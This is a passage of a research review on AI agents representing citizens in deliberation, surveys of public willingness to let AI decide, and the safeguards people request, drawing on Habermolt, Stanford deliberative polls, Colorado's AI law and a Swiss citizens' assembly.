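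In a repeat of the test using only Google's models, the final budget was 75.0% similar to the one each simulated person wanted, compared with 68.8% for groups in which that person had no agent, a gain of 6.2 points. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points. Telling an agent to write 100 words instead of 5 could therefore add about 3.4 points, over half the gain from having an agent at all. Residents who knew this would have an advantage over those who didn't, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

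### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where people's agents debate without them. An agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file, its "memory". At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion. It can also propose a joint statement. All the agents in a debate rank the proposed statements, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the winner. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. A weekly email points them to the action that a language model judges most likely to have misrepresented them.

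By May 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. *Habermolt* measures how similar these opinions were to one another, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning, but doesn't directly measure how accurate they were. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as alike, and longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive.

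This probably happens because the language model falls back on its own usual answer when the memory says little about a topic. The evidence isn't conclusive, since only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and the people who gave those interviews may have had more distinctive views. But if the explanation is right, a debate among 54 agents could contain far fewer than 54 independent opinions, which would make personal agents more like the single AI politician they were meant to avoid.

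Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had revised one. The few who left comments mostly wanted to soften claims that were too absolute, add considerations the agent had ignored, or replace jargon. One wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." The site had instructed the model to begin with a clear claim and avoid hedging words such as "however", which may have caused some of these problems.

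The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Low and Duys, who built the site, lean toward the second explanation in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. They observe that nobody bothers to check an agent if the debate won't change anything. Users might pay more attention to a real budget vote. But the more debates an agent joins, the more there is to check, and correcting its memory changes only what it writes later, so similar errors remain in earlier debates.

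Low and Duys also worry that the agent's interview questions may sway people's answers. A parent asked about children's mental health may lean toward banning social media for under-15s, but the same parent might lean against a ban if asked whether the state should control what teenagers do online. Statements that most agents can accept also tend to be bland, and two AI judges gave the site's winning statements average scores of only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them.

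Habermolt's users are probably not typical citizens. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, one of the most active was Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. The petition site Change.org has since hired Habermolt's team.

### How often the prediction is wrong

Gudiño-Rosero tested language models' predictions against 8,719 real choices between pairs of policy proposals, made by 267 volunteers during Brazil's 2022 election. He trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation. The models were right about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mostly did better than a rule that assumes people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side.

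These were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better. They also had little information about each person, so they made the same prediction for two neighbours with the same characteristics. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for company shareholders, cites research in which more personal information made predictions more accurate and less biased. In the Brazilian data, predictions were better for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and better for people with a college education.

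The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. A sample of 5% of the volunteers explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. Individual errors can cancel out in a total, but that doesn't help a person whose agent votes against their wishes.

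Errors don't always cancel out, either. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two language models predict how thousands of Americans had voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, both models were right for about 85% of voters. To see whether the mistakes favoured one party, the researchers compared each group's predicted Democratic share with its real one. In a two-party race,

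error in the group's share = |voters wrongly counted as Democrats − voters wrongly counted as Republicans| ÷ size of the group.

Suppose the AI misjudges 15 men out of 100. If it wrongly counts 8 as Democrats and 7 as Republicans, its estimate of their Democratic share is off by only 1 point. If it wrongly counts 2 as Democrats and 13 as Republicans, the estimate is off by 11 points, although the AI is right for 85% of the men in both cases. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came close to the second case, putting men's Democratic share between 8.5 and 10.6 points too low in every election. Its estimate of the gap between men and women was about three times the real size.

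Asking Claude again didn't help, because it gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of voters. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced its largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race increased the errors for racial groups. Instructing Claude not to under-represent ethnic communities doubled its error for Native Americans in 2020 to about 26 points, though that group had only 89 voters.

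In a vote between two options, a mistaken agent does its owner more harm than an empty chair, because it takes a vote from her side and gives one to the other. If an agent is right with probability p, its average contribution to her side's lead is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 votes.

An agent that is right 77% of the time is worth 0.54 of a vote on average, and one that is right 85% of the time is worth 0.70. Staying at home is worth 0, so the average person gains from having an agent, but someone whose agent always misreads her loses a full vote each time. A presidential election is also an easy test because ideology predicts people's votes so well. An agent would probably do worse on a choice between a library and a flood barrier. Qi and colleagues also excluded people who hadn't voted, who most need an agent.

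### An agent or an empty chair

Supporters of AI representation therefore compare it with having no voice. Low and Duys give the example of a tenants' committee that decides on a rent increase while most tenants are absent. People have limited time for meetings, and a citizens' assembly seats only a few dozen of them. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss technical matters that would take people a long time to learn, or confidential information that a government can't show to the public. On this view, the agents would join the human participants rather than replace them.

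One objection is that people form their views by discussing them. A resident might change her mind about the barrier after hearing from a neighbour whose basement flooded, but her agent would keep defending the opinion she had before the meeting. Anthis and colleagues found that participants changed their own budgets almost as much when an agent spoke for them (13.9 points) as when they took part themselves (15.4 points). This only partly answers the objection, because people who divide a budget among four priorities twice will give somewhat different answers anyway, and the study had no group that repeated the task with nothing in between. Gudiño-Rosero also fears "political deskilling", in which citizens who rely on an agent stop trying to understand what they are voting for. Low and Duys accept that this could happen.

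Privacy is another concern. A better agent needs a more detailed record of its owner's politics, and an authoritarian government could use such records to monitor or manipulate people. Gudiño-Rosero recommends collecting as little data as possible, but a personal agent with less data would probably guess its owner's views wrong more often.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody is clearly responsible for the agent's vote. Voters can remove a councillor and question a neighbour who voted on their behalf. Most Round 6 participants would hold the builders of AI agents primarily responsible for what the agents do. A company could reasonably answer for faulty software, but hardly for an agent's guess that one resident would accept a smaller library. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue in *Position* that users, not platforms, should control their agents. That would make it clearer whom an agent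 serves, but it would give little protection if users seldom check what the agent does. Low and Duys concede that knowing what someone would prefer falls far short of a mandate to act for her.

The objection is much weaker when the agent only argues and people cast the votes, because voters can ignore an argument that the person the agent speaks for would reject. Japan's Team Mirai, a party founded in 2025 that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, uses a chatbot to draft proposals but leaves the decisions to people. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, citizens describe a problem to the chatbot, which asks questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience, and the party's elected members decide whether to put a proposal to parliament. This deals with both unseen errors and the lack of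 human responsibility, but only for citizens who find the time to take part.

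## Who is more willing to give AI authority, and is willingness growing as AI use spreads?

AI use has spread quickly since 2022, but there is little sign that people have become more willing to let AI make decisions. Trust in AI has stayed level or fallen in most surveys that track it. Frequent users tend to think better of AI, yet most daily users in the United States would not let it make important decisions unsupervised.

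### More use, but no more authority

The Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor surveyed 5,154 US adults online in July 2026. Of these, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% of 4,767 people in November 2024. The researchers also asked about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% thought AI should play no part. The share who would let AI assist but not decide was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

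Most daily AI users must reject unsupervised AI decisions. Daily users make up 27% of the sample, while fewer than 10% of the sample accept such decisions. Even if everyone who accepts them used AI every day, that group would make up at most about 37% of daily users.

Rutgers gives these figures only for 2026, so we can't tell from them whether willingness has changed. The closest trend data are on confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* put it at 47% in late 2024, and it was 46% by August 2026. Over the same period, the share of people angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

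People who use AI daily don't know much more about it either. 82% of them say they understand the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%.

Rutgers used quotas and weighting rather than random selection, and its sample may include too many heavy AI users. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a randomly recruited panel of 1,320 US adults in June and July and found that only 16% had used AI almost every day in the past month. If heavy users are more open to AI decisions, the true share of Americans who would accept such decisions may be even lower than Rutgers found.

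The Annenberg panel suggests that heavy users of AI are more positive about it. Among people who used AI many times a month or more, 29% expected it to affect the country positively and 29% negatively, compared with 9% and 54% among people who had not used it in the past month. But heavy users were nearly as likely as non-users to say that the government has done too little to regulate AI (63% against 71%). As with trust in chatbots, these differences don't show whether using AI changes people's views. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer and found no clear change in their expectations of AI's effect on the country, but four months is a short time.

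Generative AI use is higher in Denmark than in any other European Union country, but trust in AI has not risen with it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) cites a Danish research centre's finding that private use rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, and use at work from 24% to 56%. The centre's index of trust in AI remained at 0.41. In another Danish survey, 40% of people were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% were in law and public case handling.

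Polls may understate how much influence people give AI in practice. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Those were private choices that people could usually change later. But a councillor who votes the way a chatbot suggests, without checking, gives it some authority over everyone else, even if she would tell a pollster that AI shouldn't make the final decision.

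### Before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), an older Swiss study, asked directly who should decide. It surveyed 1,514 adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in mid-2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The survey covered seven decisions, from spotting fake news and setting insurance premiums to ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. Respondents also chose the best way to make each decision, and the table gives averages across all seven, excluding people who didn't know.

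| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Few people wanted AI to decide alone in either year, and the small fall in that share could be due to chance. Support fell most for letting AI decide while a human checks. Support also depended heavily on the type of decision. In 2023, only about 3% would have let AI end a patient's therapy without human oversight.

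Baumann and colleagues conclude that gaps between social groups widened. Women were more sceptical than men about AI in the two medical decisions, and this gap grew. Women's acceptance fell clearly in five of the seven scenarios, while men's fell clearly only for loans. French speakers were less accepting than German speakers, and that gap also grew in medical cases.

The evidence for a wider education gap is less firm. On the five-point acceptance scale, university graduates scored 0.04 points above people with a middle level of education in 2022 and 0.15 points above them in 2023. Only the second difference is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the gap grew. The increase is 0.11 points, and if the two samples are independent, its standard error is

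√(0.067² + 0.058²) ≈ 0.09.

An increase of that size could easily be due to chance. The gap may have widened for particular decisions, but the average across all seven doesn't establish that it did.

The study also can't show that ChatGPT caused the fall in acceptance. It surveyed the Swiss public once before the release and once after, and other things changed in between. News coverage of AI grew sharply, so reports of its failures could have put people off even if they never tried a chatbot. There was no similar population without ChatGPT for comparison, and a single survey before the release can't show whether acceptance was already falling. Although both questionnaires defined AI with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, many people in 2023 may have been thinking of a chatbot. Baumann and colleagues describe the change as "associated" with the boom and say they can't identify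 the cause. A better test would be to interview the same people several times before and after the release, and compare those who took up chatbots with those who didn't.

The Swiss comparison stops in 2023, but a larger one runs to the end of 2024. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) repeated questions asked in 17 countries just before ChatGPT's release. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most of all in Japan, from 43% to 21%. A decline this widespread is unlikely to have a purely local cause. As Gillespie and colleagues point out, however, the surveys again used separate samples, so they show trends in the population but not changes in individuals.

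The decline may since have levelled off, judging by the flat confidence figures from Rutgers. But only the Swiss series tracked views on who should decide, and none of the seven decisions it covered was a law or a budget.

### Differences between countries

The full 2025 study by Gillespie and colleagues covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Willingness was 79% in Nigeria but between 25% and 28% in Finland and Japan. The Ipsos index shows a similar divide, with distrust of chatbots concentrated in European and English-speaking countries.

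Nearly the same share of people in emerging and advanced economies are concerned about AI's risks (78–79%). But 82% of people in emerging economies report having experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI is more valuable where it fills a serious gap, such as a shortage of doctors.

The true gap between countries is probably smaller than 18 points, because the online panels in emerging economies included too many young, urban and university-educated people, who tend to trust AI more. In Romania, 56% of respondents had a degree, compared with 45% in much richer Denmark.

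High trust in AI also doesn't mean people want it in charge. Asked how much weight AI should have in managers' decisions about matters such as hiring, promotion and pay, 45% of employees chose to give humans 75% and AI 25%, the most popular answer. Another 29% preferred an equal split, and 14% wanted humans alone to decide. Only 10% would give AI 75% of the weight, and 2% would leave the decision entirely to AI. Seventeen of the 47 countries are emerging economies. If each country supplied a similar number of employees, at most about a third of those in emerging economies could have wanted AI to have more weight than humans, even if all 12% who wanted this worked there.

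The Global Dialogues offer only a rough regional picture. In Round 6, the Collective Intelligence Project found that about one in three Asian participants trusted AI companies, while their confidence in government was lower. Europeans leaned toward public institutions and regulation. Participants from Africa and the Middle East moderately trusted AI but strongly wanted human oversight, and North Americans were divided.

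None of this shows which region would give AI the most authority. In Round 9, the 3.7% who most wanted an AI to decide were only about 40 people, too few to compare by region. IE University's 2021 question about giving AI seats in parliament is still the most direct comparison of countries on political authority. Most Chinese respondents favoured the idea and most Americans opposed it.

### Trust in government, views of AI and ideas of democracy

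Trust in government could make people either more or less willing to give AI authority. A resident who distrusts her town council might want an AI to take over the budget, or she might expect the council to rig the AI. If both reactions are common, they will partly cancel out in a survey, leaving only a weak link on average between trust in government and willingness to give AI authority.

Research on AI in general mostly finds that trusting people are more accepting of it. Biały and colleagues report in their review that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) likewise describes people with high trust in government, science and the media as more likely to accept AI in public life. These findings are evidence against the idea that distrust of politicians drives people to AI. Pickering and colleagues' British and Japanese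 data also count against it, since they show no strong link between such distrust and support for AI.

Low trust in government doesn't guarantee a demand for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,198 people judged cases about tax, welfare and bail. Their trust in government averaged only 3.0 on a seven-point scale, yet 49% of the answers favoured less AI in government and 19% favoured more. Most participants had just read a description of government by AI, and some descriptions stressed its drawbacks, so these shares may not match opinion outside the experiment.

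Comparisons between countries also give little support to a simple link between political trust and trust in AI. Danes are far more likely than Romanians to trust their parliament (67% against 25%), but they trust AI slightly less (3.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). Trust in one's country to regulate AI is also a poor predictor of trust in AI. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, as did about two-thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia. Trust in AI is high in India, but fewer than half of people in the other three countries are willing to trust it. As with the French figures on chatbots and politicians, patterns in these averages may not hold for individuals, and Lucau and colleagues warn against assuming that they do.

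Favourable views of AI are a stronger predictor. They mattered most in Pickering and colleagues' results, and they also reduced the penalty for AI moderators in the German experiment. In a statistical model of all 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues found that expecting benefits from AI had a coefficient of 0.23 for trust in it, compared with 0.11 for training and knowledge. Confidence that AI is well regulated and its makers are reliable had the largest coefficient, 0.62. That belief is much narrower than trust in government and comes close to trust in AI itself, because it includes most of the reasons for trusting AI.

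These attitudes predict whether people accept AI better than they predict whether people would give it power. People's ideas of democracy may also help explain who would give it power. Pham, O'Sullivan and Mai (2023), in *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI*, report that in König's survey of a German online panel, people who held a liberal idea of democracy were less supportive of AI in government and politics, while those who preferred rule by experts were more supportive. To tell whether ideas of democracy matter more than favourable views of AI, researchers would have to measure both in the same people and ask them about the same decision.

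Pham and colleagues' own data, from 4,006 people in eight countries in June 2021, are less useful for this purpose. Attitudes to AI averaged 3.85 out of 5 in Italy, Poland and Romania, which a standard index classes as "flawed" democracies, and 3.54 in the five "full" democracies, which include Germany and Sweden. The two groups also differ in wealth, language and experience with technology, and the survey didn't measure what individuals wanted from democracy.

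### Differences between groups

Willingness differs most consistently by education, although the direction depends on the decision. Better-educated people were more accepting of AI in Switzerland, in König's German survey and in the 47-country study. In the United States, 60% of people with graduate degrees had confidence in AI in late 2024, compared with 47% of all adults. But graduates in Britain and Japan were less willing than others to see AI replace politicians. Graduates may accept AI as a tool for assessing loans or diagnosing illness and still care more than others about who governs.

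Women were less supportive than men of AI decisions in public administration in Germany, of medical AI in Switzerland and of AI in politics in Japan. This difference did not appear in Britain or in the Swiss average across all seven decisions, and Pham and colleagues report more positive general attitudes among women in the five full democracies they studied.

Surveys have found more trust in AI among young people, but recent American data show that they are also more pessimistic than older people about its effect on the country. In late 2024, Rutgers University found the highest trust among people aged 18 to 24, at 60%, and Gillespie and colleagues also found more trust among the young. In the summer of 2026, 11% of Americans under 30 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center panel expected AI to be good for the country and 47% expected it to be bad, compared with 21% and 30% of people aged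 65 and over, who used AI much less. Jobs may be part of the reason, since 69% of the under-30s expected AI to harm employment. Young people can trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what AI will do to their careers. The Heartland poll can't be used to compare younger and older people because it included nobody over 39.

Political differences are even less stable. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so some people may have been judging the government that oversees AI as much as the technology. The Heartland poll, in which conservatives were the most willing to let AI control policy, took place after that change and might have had different results a year earlier. In Switzerland, political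 orientation made no clear difference in either year.

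## What safeguards do people ask for after they have studied the issue?

After studying and discussing AI, people tend to accept more of it, provided they know when they are dealing with a machine and can approve serious actions before an AI takes them. Much of the recent evidence comes from three exercises in October and November 2025. In the first, participants examined a Colorado law. In the second, they advised a group of technology companies on AI agents, and in the third, 40 Swiss citizens chose their own priorities. None was mainly about AI making laws or budgets, so only some of the results apply to decisions that bind everyone.

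### Colorado's law on automated decisions

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. According to the *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), it covered private-sector systems that make a "consequential decision" about someone, or are a substantial factor in one, such as whether to hire them or accept them as a tenant. The law gave people rights to information about such decisions and a way to appeal them. It also put duties on the companies that build the systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers).

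Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Deliberative Poll on the law, surveying people before and after briefing and discussion. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes two samples, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67 people respectively. Participants considered AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. The poll was about systems that score or sort people, not chatbots.

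The lab's summary covers the design and topics, but not how support for notice, explanation, correction or human appeal changed. The Colorado sample was also small, with 52 participants and 67 controls. When support is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between those two groups is about 18 percentage points, by the usual formula for random samples. For the national groups it is about 9. Tracking how each person's answers changed would make the estimates more precise, but the Colorado sample could still reveal only large shifts.

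At least one of these rights is very popular even without deliberation. In a survey by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation that campaigns for such laws, 91% of Americans wanted to be able to correct wrong information that an algorithm had used in deciding whether to interview them for a job. Discussion can hardly raise that figure, but it could show whether people still want the right after considering its costs, such as a small firm having to pay someone to check the records.

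The law participants discussed never took effect. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that the law drew criticism from the AI industry and eventually the White House, and that in August 2025 Colorado postponed its start from February to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then convened a work group to consider amendments, and on 14 May 2026 he signed a replacement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. Enforcement may start later, because the attorney general has said it will not begin before the office finishes writing the detailed rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank.

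The replacement keeps several rights for individuals. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that when an automated decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can request the personal data the system used, correct factual errors, and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". However, Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that companies must offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable, and that people can't sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation.

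Most of the requirements dropped from Colorado's AI law were meant to prevent harm. Deployers no longer need a detailed risk management policy or a lengthy impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination is also gone, although the state's existing discrimination laws still apply. This leaves more of the work to the person affected. A rejected applicant has to read the company's description, suspect a mistake, request her data and ask for a review. Many people won't get that far, and those who do will correct their own cases but won't necessarily fix the system for anyone else.

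It is hard to credit the poll with the rights that survived, because they already had influential supporters. In *AI policy group makes recommendations on implementing state's first-of-its-kind 2024 artificial intelligence* (Birkeland, 2026), Senator Rodriguez, a sponsor of the law, says he wanted consumers to have access to the decision and "an opportunity to correct", and calls these his "core values". The governor's work group consisted of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates. The advocates may well have argued for what the poll's participants wanted, but they were not a random sample of the public.

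### Technology companies consult the public on AI agents

The Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum was about the product decisions companies make when they build AI agents, such as whether an agent may book a trip or pay a bill without asking. Stanford's lab ran the forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India met in small groups on Stanford's AI-assisted video platform. The organisers describe the participants as nationally representative samples.

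Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* gave the companies' reasons for the forum, which were to improve "product market fit" (how well products match what customers want) and to build trust and legitimacy with users. It also promised to publish the findings. The forum drew on Round 6 of the Global Dialogues, in which most participants wanted AI agents to ask permission before high-stakes actions. Nearly half also wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, the Collective Intelligence Project reports.

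Forum participants likewise favoured agents for low-risk work and were cautious about medical and financial uses, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action. Meta adds that they consistently prioritised being told when they were dealing with an agent. They also liked agents that adapt to local culture, provided the agents ask users about their norms rather than guess from their location or language.

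These summaries give the direction of opinion but no percentages, so they don't show how many participants still rejected medical or financial agents even with every safeguard in place.

Approval before the final step is a safeguard because it lets a user stop a payment that she would struggle to recover. But it gives her control only at the end. If an agent compares 20 insurance policies and presents one for approval, she can refuse it, but she may never learn about a better one the agent passed over. The user who gives approval also isn't always the person at risk. If a landlord uses an agent to screen tenants and approves each of its choices, that approval doesn't protect an applicant whom the agent wrongly marked as unreliable.

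The companies' responses leave it unclear whether the forum changed any product. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the participants' views underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already among the company's main concerns. Meta hopes the forum can become a "blueprint" for further consultation. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. The lab and Meta have also held separate forums on wearable AI devices. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports that 300 Americans and 250 Indians took part and discussed privacy and the controls users should have.

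### Forty citizens in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss citizens' assembly gave participants much more control over the agenda. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and paid for it together with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, designed and ran the discussions.

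According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers recruited the 40 members from 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office drew at random from the French-speaking regions. People at those addresses received a letter with a link to a survey and an invitation to volunteer. Because the volunteers differed from the people who only answered the survey, the organisers used a weighted draw that gave volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance of being selected.

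| Stage | People | Share with a university-level degree | Share on the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the invitation | 7,000 | | |
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for all four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The draw removed the excess of graduates and partly made up for the shortage of right-wing participants. It couldn't correct for self-selection, since only 2.5% of the people invited had shown they were willing to spend two weekends talking about AI. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged some people from even answering the survey.

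On the first weekend, members heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. The groups identified eight clusters of issues. On the second weekend they reduced these to five, set objectives for each and drafted 20 proposals, voting where they had to choose between them. They deliberated without AI, unlike the participants in Stanford's forum.

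Several of the proposals concern oversight, transparency or rights:

- a new federal office for AI and new technologies, to set and carry out a national strategy that respects human rights and Swiss values;
- legislation and an independent audit body, to check whether AI meets ethical criteria and standards of good practice;
- commissions, audits and further citizens' assemblies, in which politicians, experts and citizens would guide the strategy and assess how well it is working;
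- a label with a tamper-proof digital signature, to prove that a human made a work, and federal recognition for that label;
- a right for authors to refuse to let AI use or modify their work, along with stronger copyright law.

Members also wanted courses on data protection and online scams, help for people who lose their jobs to AI, and a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses. They asked for more money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts so that people would keep meeting in person.

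The assembly's best-known message, "AI, good servant, bad master", comes from the report's preamble, which summarises members' closing remarks. In those remarks, members did not support AI making decisions in their place and called for limits on its power to decide autonomously. But none of the proposals specifies which decisions AI may not make or gives individuals the right to an explanation or a human appeal. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* nevertheless presents the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control". Members clearly cared about human control but didn't turn it into a rule that a parliament could adopt.

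The survey of 734 residents may explain why appeals were missing. Respondents rated their concern about six possible problems, and biased or unfair decisions ranked last, with 50% very or extremely concerned. By comparison, 81% were that concerned about hacking and other malicious uses, and 77% about deepfakes and disinformation. People who fear fraudsters more than unfair algorithms are likely to ask for a cybercrime task force before an appeals procedure.

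Nine in ten respondents in the survey also said that AI systems should always make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and 2% disagreed. Seven in ten wanted public authorities to regulate AI's development strictly. Respondents were much more divided over who should be mainly responsible for governing AI. The Swiss government was the most common choice at 31%, while 17% chose independent oversight bodies, 6% chose the technology companies and 27% didn't know.

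When respondents could pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, 68% picked the protection of personal data. The report gives the other results as shares of all answers. Converting these to shares of respondents suggests that about 41% picked ethical guidelines and transparency, and 40% picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The response rate was about 10%, so these figures describe people interested enough to reply, but the 90% support for disclosure is so high that a large majority of other residents probably favor it too.

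### Six kinds of safeguard

The measures that people often call "oversight" or "transparency" do different things. Disclosure means telling people that AI is involved. An explanation covers what part the AI played or the reasons for the result. A requirement for a human decision means that a person makes or approves the choice before it takes effect. An appeal lets someone challenge the choice afterwards. In an independent audit, an outside body checks the system as a whole. A public say over the rules lets citizens influence what AI may do.

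The table compares what participants asked for in the forum and the assembly with what Colorado's new law provides.

| Safeguard | Industry-Wide Forum | Swiss assembly | Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A priority for participants | A label for human-made work | Transparency duties for companies |
| Explanation | General calls for transparency | No specific proposal | Plain-language description after an adverse decision |
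| Human decision | User approval before risky actions | In the preamble only | No general requirement |
| Appeal | Not among the main findings | No proposal | Human review where commercially reasonable |
| Independent audit | Not among the main findings | An independent audit body | No general requirement |
| Public say over the rules | Consultation by the companies | Further assemblies and mixed commissions | None for citizens as a group |

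Disclosure has the broadest support, but people want different forms of it. Most Swiss survey respondents wanted machines to identify themselves. Under the assembly's label, human authors would instead mark their own work as human-made, perhaps because dishonest users of AI have little reason to label theirs. The label would help someone buying a novel, but a job applicant couldn't use it to find out that software had rejected her.

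Most of the other differences come from the questions each group considered. The forum asked how people would use a company's products, and participants asked for controls that a company can build into them. The Swiss members addressed politicians and society, so they proposed new offices and audit bodies. Colorado's legislators were thinking of one person dealing with one company. An empty cell in the table therefore doesn't mean that people rejected a safeguard. The forum's participants might have welcomed an independent auditor if the organisers had made auditing a main topic.

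The safeguards also can't easily replace one another. An applicant can appeal only if she knows that AI played a part, and an explanation helps her decide whether to appeal. An audit might reveal that the system marks down applicants from one district, which no applicant could see from her own rejection, but it wouldn't show whether any particular application should have succeeded.

### Does discussion make people more accepting of AI?

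In most of the exercises that measured it, people thought better of AI after discussing it. The best evidence comes from a Deliberative Poll by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues on three possible uses of AI in government: placing refugees, assigning people to welfare-to-work programmes, and deciding on parole. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants were more supportive of these uses overall once they knew more about the cases. These decisions concern individuals, but public authorities make them, so the poll is more relevant to questions of political power than the forum on shopping and booking agents.

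Meta's exercises had similar results. In the 2023 forum on chatbots, positive views increased most noticeably among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. A forum in October 2024 dealt with AI agents, and Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries saw more benefits in AI after deliberating. In Switzerland, the 39 of 40 members who filled in a final questionnaire viewed AI more favourably on average than at the start, and the change was statistically significant.

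The Swiss members came to view AI more favourably but still wanted limits on it. People can decide that AI is useful and still think it needs auditing. Similarly, in the Industry-Wide Forum, people accepted riskier uses on the condition that there were safeguards. Acceptance can also rise and still be low. If support for AI in parole decisions rose from 20% to 30%, most participants would still not support it.

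Deliberative Polls with a control group allow a firmer conclusion than the Swiss exercise. The effect of taking part is

effect = (participants' change) − (control group's change).

If support rose by 8 points among participants and by 3 points among people who stayed at home, the event would account for 5 points of the increase. The Swiss assembly had no control group, so other events that November or the good mood at the end of four successful days could have contributed to the change.

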